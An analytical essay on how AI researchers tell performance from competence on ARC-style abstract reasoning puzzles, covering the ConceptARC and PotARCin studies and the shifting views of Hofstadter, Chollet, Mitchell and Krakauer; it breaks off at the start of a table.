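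Performance is a system's score on a test, and competence is the general ability the test's designers want to measure. A score can overstate or understate competence. Mitchell gives an example of each from psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025.

Clever Hans was a German horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans got the right answers by reading small changes in people's expressions that told him when to stop tapping, not by doing arithmetic.

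The other example is Jean Piaget's observation that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they did not know it still existed. Many later researchers think that babies do know, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

Language models could go wrong in either way on grid puzzles. A model given a puzzle as text might produce the right grid by using some accidental feature of the numbers, much as Hans used people's faces. Or it might understand a puzzle shown as a picture but misread the grid's size.

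### o3 and people on ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of error in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which was titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* until they revised it in October 2026. They used the 480 items of ConceptARC, the group's easier ARC-style puzzles from 2023, and asked each model to state its rule in words along with its grid. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got right on a single guess, at medium reasoning effort where that setting existed. In some runs, the model could write and run Python code.

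| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 77.7 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 14.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

People scored 73.0%, counting only their first try at each puzzle. The 2023 study reported their score as 91% because it counted all three tries. People worked from pictures, whereas o3 beat them only when it was given the grids as text.

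When the researchers accepted grids with formatting errors (stray brackets or commas), Claude's text score rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's. The other models' text scores without Python rose by at most three points.

### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea that the puzzle's author had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the solved examples but relies on something else. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples. This invented puzzle, with grids written as numbers the way the models received them, shows the difference:

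```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
0 7 7 0     0 7 7 0       5 5 0 0     5 5 0 0       0 3 3 0
0 2 2 0  →  0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1  →  0 0 0 0       0 8 8 0  →  ?
```

The intended rule is "keep the upper object", which leaves the 3s. "Keep the object with the higher number" also fits both examples, but on the test it leaves the 8s. "Keep the object on the left" is incorrect, because in the first example neither object is further left. If the test had 8s at the top and 3s at the bottom, the first two rules would give the same grid, and nobody could tell from the score which one a model had used.

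o3 did something similar on a real puzzle about above and below. Its rule depended on finding the "largest non-zero colour", because in both examples the colour that mattered happened to have the higher number. ARC's designers assigned those numbers arbitrarily, and a person looking at coloured squares cannot see them.

Mitchell describes a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes for which the models gave all three kinds of rule. Claude gave the intended rule, which was about orientation. Gemini gave an unintended rule about the numbers that stand for colours, which fitted the examples but led to a wrong grid. o3's rule did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

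### How often models found the intended rule

The next table covers only puzzles with a correct grid and gives the percentage of stated rules in each group. The models worked from text at medium effort.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| o3, with Python | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
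| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |
| People, clear rules only | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | – |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can substantially overestimate how well models grasp the intended ideas. The models used unintended rules far more often than people did, but the size of the overall gap depends on how many of people's unclear rules were the intended ones. o3 produced both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 53% of items. For people, the figure is 54% if none of the unclear rules was the intended one and 68% if all of them were. So o3 was between 1 and 15 points behind people by this stricter measure, although it led them by 4 points on grids alone.

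When o3 stated an unintended rule, it was also less likely to get the grid right. We calculate from the published percentages that it got about 61% of grids right in those cases, compared with about 97% when it stated the intended rule. Nearly half of its wrong grids came with an unintended rule.

Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 68% to 77%, but the share of all items on which it stated the intended rule barely changed, from about 54% to 55%. The share on which it stated an unintended rule rose from about 21% to 28%. With more reasoning, o3 seems to have replaced rules that did not fit the examples with unintended rules that did. These figures come from one run at each effort level, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

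Unintended rules were much more common for some concepts than for others. In puzzles about which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the stack, they made up 71% of the models' rules that fit the puzzles. Claude, for example, picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. A shape with others on top of it does tend to fill less of its box, but the rule would fail if a thin shape were on top of the stack.

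Sorting rules takes judgement, and when four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. The models also varied from run to run. On 48 items that each model attempted three times, the overall percentages stayed about the same, but a model's rules fell into the same group all three times on only a little over half of the items. An unintended rule on one attempt therefore doesn't mean the model can't find the intended one. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items.

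### Do stated rules explain the answers?

A model could produce its grid one way and then describe a different rule, so the researchers compared each stated rule with the grid. When the models received the tasks as text and could use Python, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. These figures exclude unclear rules and badly formatted grids.

Mitchell takes this as evidence that the rules are faithful to how the models produced their grids, but calls them "only a first approximation" to an explanation. That caution seems right, because a model could also make up a matching rule after producing its grid. The evidence is most convincing when a rule fits all the examples and also accounts for a particular wrong grid, since a rule made up to match a wrong grid would probably not fit the examples too.

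The long reasoning that a model writes before it answers is less trustworthy. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Mitchell said that this text may not reflect what happens inside the model. The article also describes an experiment by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a reasoning task did not suffer. The ConceptARC study avoids part of this problem because it uses the short rule in the final answer and checks it against the grid. A stronger test would change the rule partway through an answer and check whether the grid changed to match.

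### Puzzles shown as pictures

When the items were shown as pictures, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for about 30% of the items. With Python, those figures rose to 29% and 40%. Gemini had the largest gap of the models using Python, with 6% of the grids right and the intended rule stated for 24% of the items.

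The models often misread the number of rows and columns, put an object slightly out of place, or confused the numbers for the colours. The researchers found these visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues similarly traced about 80% of failures on similar puzzles to perception. But o3's 40% is a low score for finding rules, and the study cannot show how many more rules o3 would have found if it had seen the grids correctly.

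### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Two or three examples always fit more than one rule. The education writer Stephen Downes objected that the puzzles expect solvers to work out what the author had in mind. On this view, a model that finds a different rule that fits the examples has reasoned well and has only failed to guess which rule the author intended.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object more generally to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a strategy cannot show real competence if it differs from a human one. They also warn against overlooking side demands that make a competent model perform badly, such as the need to read pictures here.

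Beger and colleagues partly agree. They label unintended rules "correct" and accept that nonhuman reasoning can be desirable, as when AI finds patterns in protein data that people would miss. But they argue that models need to grasp human abstractions to generalise as people expect and explain themselves in terms people understand. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems.

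Whether an unintended rule is a flaw depends on the rule. For one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to check whether a square touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers list this as a substitute for the idea of containment, but it is close to a definition of "outside" and should work on most new puzzles of this kind. Claude's rule about sparse colours would fail if the shapes changed. Both count as unintended, so the 22% figure for o3 probably overstates how often it abstracted poorly.

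Rules about colour numbers are the clearest failures, because they stop working when the colours are renumbered. In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, and gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles in both forms. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so GPT-5.2 depended on the digits to some extent, though it might also find rows of punctuation harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any numbers to exploit.

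People never saw the numbers, so they couldn't take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues concede that people might take them too if they worked from text, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing an inference others had made, that high scores on these same text grids prove humanlike abstraction. Their evidence undermines that inference, but it doesn't establish that the models' rules are worse than the ones people would find in rows of digits.

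### Five uses of one rule

The group's next study borrowed an idea from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate fronts with nothing behind them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then identified them as not rhyming.

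They define the problem in terms of how a solver interprets a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

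In other words, the model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but it still has the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing. Most of the seven were not reasoning models, and all are now old.

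Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this approach to ARC. Their benchmark tests five uses of each puzzle's rule, shown here with the rule "keep the upper object":

| Use | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid | Write code that deletes everything except the upper object |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five before-and-after pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which the lower object survives |
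| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw two objects, then the same grid with only the upper one |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing it too much | Remove a lower object that should have gone |
| Inversion | Given an "after" grid, supply a possible "before" grid | Add an object below the one shown |

For each puzzle, one program generates new examples and another applies the correct rule, so a computer can mark every answer. The program a model writes to define the rule has to work on the original examples, about 250 stored pairs and 50 new ones. To pass classification, the model has to judge all five pairs correctly. Each test uses a new conversation, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples every time.

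### The fall of 25 to 52 points

The researchers ran five models twice on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, which they estimate are harder than ARC-AGI-1 but easier than ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the percentage of puzzles passed. "One grid" is the ordinary ARC task, and "weakest use" is the lowest of a model's five separate scores. The fifth column gives the score the model would get on all five uses if its failures on each were unrelated.

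| Model | One grid | Weakest use | All five | All five, if unrelated | New puzzles, one grid | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 75.9 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 42.4 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |

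The models' scores on the public puzzles fell by 25 to 52 points when they had to get all five uses right instead of one grid. Much of this drop is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence of shallow understanding than it seems. A solver who passes each of five tests 85% of the time, with unrelated failures, will pass all five only 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell point out. Every model scored 7 to 18.5 points higher than it would have if its failures were unrelated, because hard puzzles tend to cause failures on several uses at once.

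GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 46.6% of puzzles. This score could not exceed 73.6%, its score on the weakest use, and would have been close to that if GPT-5.4 had made no slips and had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all. If failures on the five uses were unrelated, the score would have been 34%. The actual score is nearer to 34%, so GPT-5.4 often handled a puzzle in some ways and failed it in others, but this could come from careless slips as well as from a partial grasp of the rule.

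Several results suggest that some failures were slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles in both. The researchers then tested it ten more times on each of 20 puzzles it had passed, using new examples, and it failed at least once on 15 of them. Yet the programs it had originally written for those 20 puzzles never failed, even on thousands of new grids. GPT-5.4 had clearly found those rules at least once, but its success at inferring and applying them by hand varied.

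Beger, Yi and Mitchell also asked whether testing five different uses reveals more failures than testing one use five times. On the same kind of puzzle, five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a typical single use. They present this as the main practical argument for their approach. However, they report in a footnote that the figures fall to 15.0% and 14.4% without constrained generation, so nearly all of the advantage depends on that one use.

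### New puzzles

The scores of 1% to 8% on P-ARC are more worrying, although they come from only 50 puzzles, each run twice. Even on the ordinary one-grid task, GPT-5.4 fell from 84% on the public puzzles to 31% on P-ARC. P-ARC is harder than the public puzzles, but models also had an unfair advantage on the public ones. Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on them, OpenAI trained the early version of o3 on some of them, and other developers probably did the same.

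Every model did worst on the new puzzles when it had to write the program, succeeding 6% to 25% of the time. Most failed programs ran properly but produced wrong grids, so the mistake was usually in the rule rather than the coding. Models also had trouble judging examples when the faulty ones came from people's mistakes, accepting 47% to 71% of them on the new puzzles. GPT-5.4 accepted none of the faulty examples made by changing a colour or corrupting the rule's program.

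Some of those human mistakes may be reasonable answers under a different rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and found that wrong answers to a puzzle often converged on the same grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell acknowledge that a pair they mark as faulty may fit another rule that also explains the examples. They say classification tests whether a model follows the benchmark's intended rule, so it is open to the same objection as the ConceptARC study.

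### Contradicting a correct rule

The strongest claim in *PotARCin* is that models "frequently contradict" a rule they have stated correctly. Because the rule is stated as a program, the researchers could run it and compare the result with the model's other answers. They looked only at programs that solved the puzzle's original examples and test. On the public puzzles, these programs agreed with 99.1% of the model's other answers that were right, but only 21.1% of those that were wrong.

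The 21.1% figure is weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves, because a low percentage is nearly guaranteed. If a program applies the correct rule and the model's other answer breaks that rule, the two will almost always disagree. They can agree only when the program has a flaw that the original examples did not reveal.

A more useful figure is how often a model gave a wrong answer after writing a correct program. It was about 9% on the public puzzles, going by the published counts (7% for classification, 10% for inversion and 16% for constrained generation). On the new puzzles it was about 24%, based on 891 answers, nearly half of them from Claude.

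A contradiction also doesn't show that the model failed to apply a rule it had inferred. Each test took place in a new conversation, where the model could not see the program it had written, so it may have inferred a different rule the second time. Giving the model its own program before asking it to judge or repair examples would distinguish between the two explanations.

### What would people score?

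Nobody has published a human score for all five uses. The ConceptARC study has an incomplete comparison with people, and *PotARCin* has none. Each new puzzle's author showed it to colleagues, usually two or three, and included it if at least one produced the correct output grid. That check covered only the ordinary ARC task, and the colleagues were not typical solvers. Beger, Yi and Mitchell call it a feasibility check and leave a formal study for later.

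They expect that a person who has properly learned a rule could also define it, repair broken examples and recognise valid ones. Mancoridis and colleagues build a similar assumption about people into their definition of a keystone, which is a question that someone can answer only if they understand the concept. But people make mistakes too. In the experiments by Ahn and colleagues, participants solved about 80% to 90% of the ordinary puzzles with three tries at each. If someone passed each of the five uses at those rates and their failures were unrelated, they would pass all five on 33% to 59% of puzzles. The models scored 21% to 58%. Most adults would also fail the definition test because they cannot write Python, so a fair human study would have to accept rules in plain words.

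Without such a study, it is unclear from the scores whether models understand these rules less flexibly than people do. But the scores do show that a model's success on one grid is a poor guide to whether it will succeed at everything else the rule allows. For example, Gemini and Claude were less than two points apart on the ordinary task but more than 20 points apart on all five uses.

### Low effort and newer models

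The researchers generally ran the models in *PotARCin* at low reasoning effort, because testing five uses multiplies the number of requests and the cost. When they turned off Claude's reasoning, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, and it did worse on each use individually. A higher effort setting might have raised the scores, though on ConceptARC extra effort had improved o3's grids without bringing it closer to the intended rules.

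The models in both studies are also no longer the best available. Beger and colleagues, whose ConceptARC study used models from 2025, list the lack of newer ones as a limitation but argue that the distinction between performance and competence applies to any model. The distinction does, but the percentages may have changed a great deal. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models, and GPT-6 Astra had learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. A rule based on a coincidence in the first level of such a game would usually fail on later levels, so that result is some evidence that newer models find rules that carry over. A more direct test would be to have them state their rules for P-ARC, with the colours renumbered at random.

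## How the skeptics revised their positions

Hofstadter and Chollet changed their expectations sharply as the models improved. Mitchell acknowledged the models' achievements but kept most of her objections, and Krakauer turned to asking what intelligence and science are for. Critics say that the skeptics raised their standards whenever a model met the old ones. We can check that charge against the dates when they published each standard.

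### Hofstadter in 2023

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind before any reasoning model existed. In 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3 answered nonsensical questions with confident nonsense and had no idea it was doing so. In an interview about a year later, after GPT-4 came out, he said AI's progress had overturned some of his core beliefs and that he expected machines to surpass people soon, which frightened him. He still criticized the models' writing, and that July he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

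Hofstadter had spent more than forty years arguing that analogy is central to thought, so his reversal shows how far the models had exceeded an expert's expectations. But he was reacting to their general fluency and reported no new experiment, so his reversal is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could make analogies.

### Chollet from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because he thought the industry had become too absorbed in language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* in October 2026, after Chollet's forecasts had changed.

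Chollet set out the theory behind his criticism in December 2024, when ARC Prize published the results for o3-preview. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs, and the model applies it. Such a model can become very good at anything its training covers, but it can't handle a new kind of problem, which would require combining stored programs into a new one. For example, a model might be able to count holes in a shape and to sort shapes by size, yet fail a puzzle that requires it to do one and then the other.

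Chollet thought o3 had overcome this limitation. He believed its written reasoning served as a new program for each puzzle. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He still held that a larger GPT-4 could not have achieved it, and that o3 was not AGI because it failed some very easy tasks.

How much Chollet conceded depends on whether o3 counts as a language model. If it does, a language model had done what he thought language models could not do. He instead described o3 as a language model guiding a search, which lets him keep his older claim about language models on their own, though his description of the search was a guess. In 2019, he had also expected that developers would first need to write a programming language with core knowledge built in. That expectation held up less well, because OpenAI did not report doing this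 for o3.

Chollet also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written. This does not fit reasoning models well, because they learn largely from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. His other reservation was that o3 wrote its "programs" in ordinary language, so it could not run them to see whether they worked. That has become less important. In one test on the ARC-AGI-3 games, described by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict how patrols would move, then checked its predictions against what happened. This is much closer to the program synthesis that Chollet had recommended.

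After Astra's results in September 2026, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his AGI forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Astra learned most of the games in fewer moves than people, but they cover a small part of what people can learn.

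### Mitchell from o3 to "Jagged Intelligence"

Three days after the o3 announcement, Mitchell called the model's performance on ARC "quite amazing". She wanted to know whether o3 solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction that ARC was meant to measure. In her aiguide newsletter, she wrote that a system with an abstract idea should be able to use it in a variation of the same puzzle, in other puzzles about the same concept, and in settings unrelated to coloured grids. She wanted future tests to measure all three, include more than 100 hidden puzzles, and have separate categories for different amounts of computing.

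Mitchell's column in *Science* the following March was titled "Artificial Intelligence Learns to Reason", but her newsletter post about it was titled "AI learns to reason (or does it?)". By July 2026 she had no doubt that the new training helped. "It works. It improves things," she told Quanta Magazine. She still questioned whether the text a model writes before answering shows how it got the answer, and how much of that text the model needs. The magazine cites a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by openly available reasoning models had little effect on their answers to maths questions.

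In March 2026, Riley asked Melanie Mitchell whether language models were the best route to humanlike intelligence (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She replied that dealing with new situations takes something like a "world model", or a collection of them, and that analogy is very much part of this. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that can be used to predict what will happen. She did not think language models had this capacity yet. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient.

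Three months later she took a firmer position in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. (The journal chose that title. Hers was "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", as she explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*.) She quoted Browning and LeCun's forecast that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, which she and Krakauer had quoted in 2022 as one side of a debate. In 2026 she argued for it, on the grounds that people actively seek information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them, and language models do none of this.

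The forecast is hard to test on current models because none of the leading ones learns from language alone. Mitchell herself notes that developers also train them on human feedback, conversation, coding and hard maths problems, so ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models". If one of them came to match people in every respect, Browning and LeCun could still say that language alone had not done it.

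In the essay, Mitchell credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and contributions to mathematics, biology, weather prediction and drug design. "Jagged" refers to the uneven abilities that remain. A person who can solve advanced maths problems can almost certainly solve easy ones, but Mitchell argues that we can't assume this of an AI system. She also says that AI systems still fail in unhumanlike ways, even though they have improved.

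Her examples don't establish that, because her claim is about the systems of 2026 and the examples come from older ones. They include Apple's kiwi problem from 2024, GPT-4's drop on programming questions published after its training ended, and a 2018 image classifier that tended to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. These are good examples of how a score can mislead, but her own group's study of GPT-5.4 and other recent models would have been better evidence for her claim.

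Her central claim has also changed. In 2021 she wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction. In 2026 she wrote that whatever world models these systems may have, they "are not like ours". The newer claim is easier to defend, because a system could outperform people at everything and still work differently, but it also predicts less. To test it, someone would have to name a task on which a world model unlike ours should fail.

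### Transfer and mathematics

In July 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, Steven Strogatz asked Mitchell what had surprised her most. She said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far. When he read back her 2021 remark that machines could not transfer their skills, she said "I don't know how to talk about this notion of transfer" for a model that has been "trained on everything", especially in mathematics.

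Transfer is hard to test in a language model. When someone who has only studied algebra solves a geometry problem, we know they have carried something over, but a language model has read about both, and outsiders can't check what else was in its training data. Researchers can still test transfer with new problems. ARC Prize did this with its hidden games, and Mitchell's own group did it with 50 new puzzles, on which scores fell sharply. An unsolved maths problem is also a fair test, since the training data may contain all the ideas needed for a proof but not the proof itself.

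Strogatz was thinking of the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved in May 2026. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The model combined two areas of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried before, which Mitchell said she considered creative. It also reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundreds. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wondered how many wrong paths OpenAI's model had tried and how it recognized when it was on the right one.

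Those are good questions about how OpenAI's model works, but the comparison with Lenat's program is limited, because his program could not tell which of its ideas were interesting, whereas the model produced a proof. People also follow many wrong paths before they find a proof, and few would take that as a sign that they can't reason.

Mitchell asked whether success in pure mathematics would spread to other fields or turn out like the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. She leaned toward the chess comparison, and doubted that solving every Erdős problem would give the average person reason to fear for their job. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, and such models also write software and learn unfamiliar games. Her point about jobs is stronger. In 2016 the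 AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, and ten years later there was a shortage of them. Mitchell's explanation is that a job is more than a list of separate tasks, so a program that does well on a test of reading scans cannot necessarily replace a radiologist.

Mitchell also repeated an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. People see pure mathematics as the height of intelligence, but it may suit machines better than everyday life does. She had made much the same argument in 2021, so she did not invent it to explain away the proof. But the argument can explain away any success, because whatever a machine masters can be called easy for machines. To avoid that, a skeptic has to predict which easy things machines will still fail at. Chollet did this with ARC, and machines eventually succeeded at it.

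### The six principles

Mitchell's main proposal since the arrival of reasoning models is a set of six principles for testing them. She presented it in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and published it in *AI Magazine* in 2026. The summary of her talk, NeurIPS's *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, begins by accepting that AI systems had exceeded human performance on many tests of humanlike abilities. She argued that researchers should study these systems the way psychologists study babies and animals, which also cannot reliably explain how they think. These are the principles, with examples from her talk and her conversation with Strogatz:

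1. **Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.** A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
2. **Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments.** An AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams well, until someone removed the diagrams and found that it could still answer them.
3. **Vary the test.** Lewis and Mitchell did this when they moved letters around in the alphabet.
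4. **Ask how the system gets its answers.** Developmental psychologists have worked out a good deal about how children represent numbers just by watching what they do.
5. **Separate performance from competence.** Some small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked directly which sentences were grammatical.
6. **Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint you.** As a student, Mitchell helped to show that a widely published hypothesis of her own adviser's was not supported, and several papers came out of it.

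Her longest example illustrates the second principle. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up in one scene, and a different puppet pushed it down in another. The infants then usually reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but didn't bounce in the other scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants now usually chose the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied in 2015 that changes in the new version might have stopped infants from seeing what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

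Mitchell thinks AI research needs this kind of argument, and the debate over letter strings and computer code shows it can work. But the puppet debate took 17 years, and AI companies replace their models within months. When Mitchell's group published its study of o3's rules, newer models were already available. The principles are therefore most useful when researchers turn them into tests they can quickly rerun on new models, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell did with their five-use benchmark.

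In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell complained that people who publish negative results get called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and are told that such results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She ended by proposing that "rather than harder benchmarks, we need more rigorous evaluation methods". But researchers can have both. A rigorous test that every model passes can't show how the models differ, and ARC-AGI-3 revealed a weakness in early 2026 models because it was harder for them than earlier versions.

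### Krakauer on emergence and the purpose of science

David Krakauer's most direct response to language models since 2022 is *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which he wrote with Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer. A journal of the Royal Society published it in 2026. In complexity science, emergence means that a system with many parts has new properties at a larger scale, and a much simpler description can capture them. A gas contains trillions of molecules, for example, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict much of its behaviour.

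AI researchers often use "emergence" more loosely, for an ability that seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell cite a paper on whether such jumps are a mirage. They might be, because a test that marks only the final answer can show a leap when the model has improved gradually. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time. It will get all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will solve about 60% of such problems (0.95¹⁰).

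The three authors also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A system may gain capabilities as it grows, which fits the slogan "more is different". Intelligence, as they see it, means solving problems ever faster and with less effort, or "less is more". For example, one multiplication program might store the answer to every problem up to 999 × 999, about a million entries, while another stores only the times tables and the method of long multiplication. Both would score the same on three-digit numbers, but the second stores far less and can also multiply four-digit numbers. By this standard only the second program shows intelligence, and a high score alone doesn't show which kind of program a model resembles.

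The idea follows from the 2022 survey, in which Mitchell and Krakauer tied understanding to compact models such as Newton's laws. It also resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency. But it is hard to decide what a system should use less of. If it is experience, GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, since it needed about half as many moves per level as people did. But people used far less energy. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Astra's price covers much more than electricity. Astra's shorthand notes are a better sign of compactness, since they reduced each game to a few rules. To apply the test properly, though, researchers would need to know whether the network itself had found a compact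 solution.

In *Science After Super Intelligence*, published in Nautilus in November 2026, Krakauer and his Santa Fe colleague Christopher Kempes turned to the question of what scientists would do if machines came to solve every useful problem faster than people. They did not say whether they expected this. They answered that science also aims at understanding, which people would still have to gain for themselves. If aliens landed with all the answers, they argued, people would need generations to learn them.

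They support this with three cases in which machines overtook people and the activity survived. Chess is more popular than ever, and grandmasters train with programs that no human can beat. A sports car could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, but people still watch runners. Cheap quartz watches nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry, which recovered by making mechanical watches that show off the maker's skill.

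These examples make it plausible that people will go on doing science for its own sake, but they give less reason to think science will last as a profession. Chess fans want to see people play, but a patient who needs a new drug doesn't care whether a person discovered it. Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science, so if machines supplied the useful results, scientists would need another argument for their funding.

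Mitchell had raised the same concern in July, when she asked a conference panel on AI in science whether the new tools would add to human understanding of the world. The panellists asked why they should care about that. Santa Fe Institute's *Proofs and reasons* describes a working group there on what it means to understand a proof. Simon DeDeo, who co-organised the group, said the question matters more now that machines prove theorems once thought to be at the "absolute outer edge of human possibility".

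### Did the skeptics move the goalposts?

It is normal for researchers to set a harder test after a machine passes an easier one, provided they admit that it passed. Refusing to count a result that they had said would count is more serious. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine, saying it was more productive to discuss what models can do than to say "they can only do that because of X". He also dismissed Apple's 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models, saying its results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have.

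The table shows when the skeptics published their main standards.

| Standard | First published | Before or after a model's success? |
|---|---|---|
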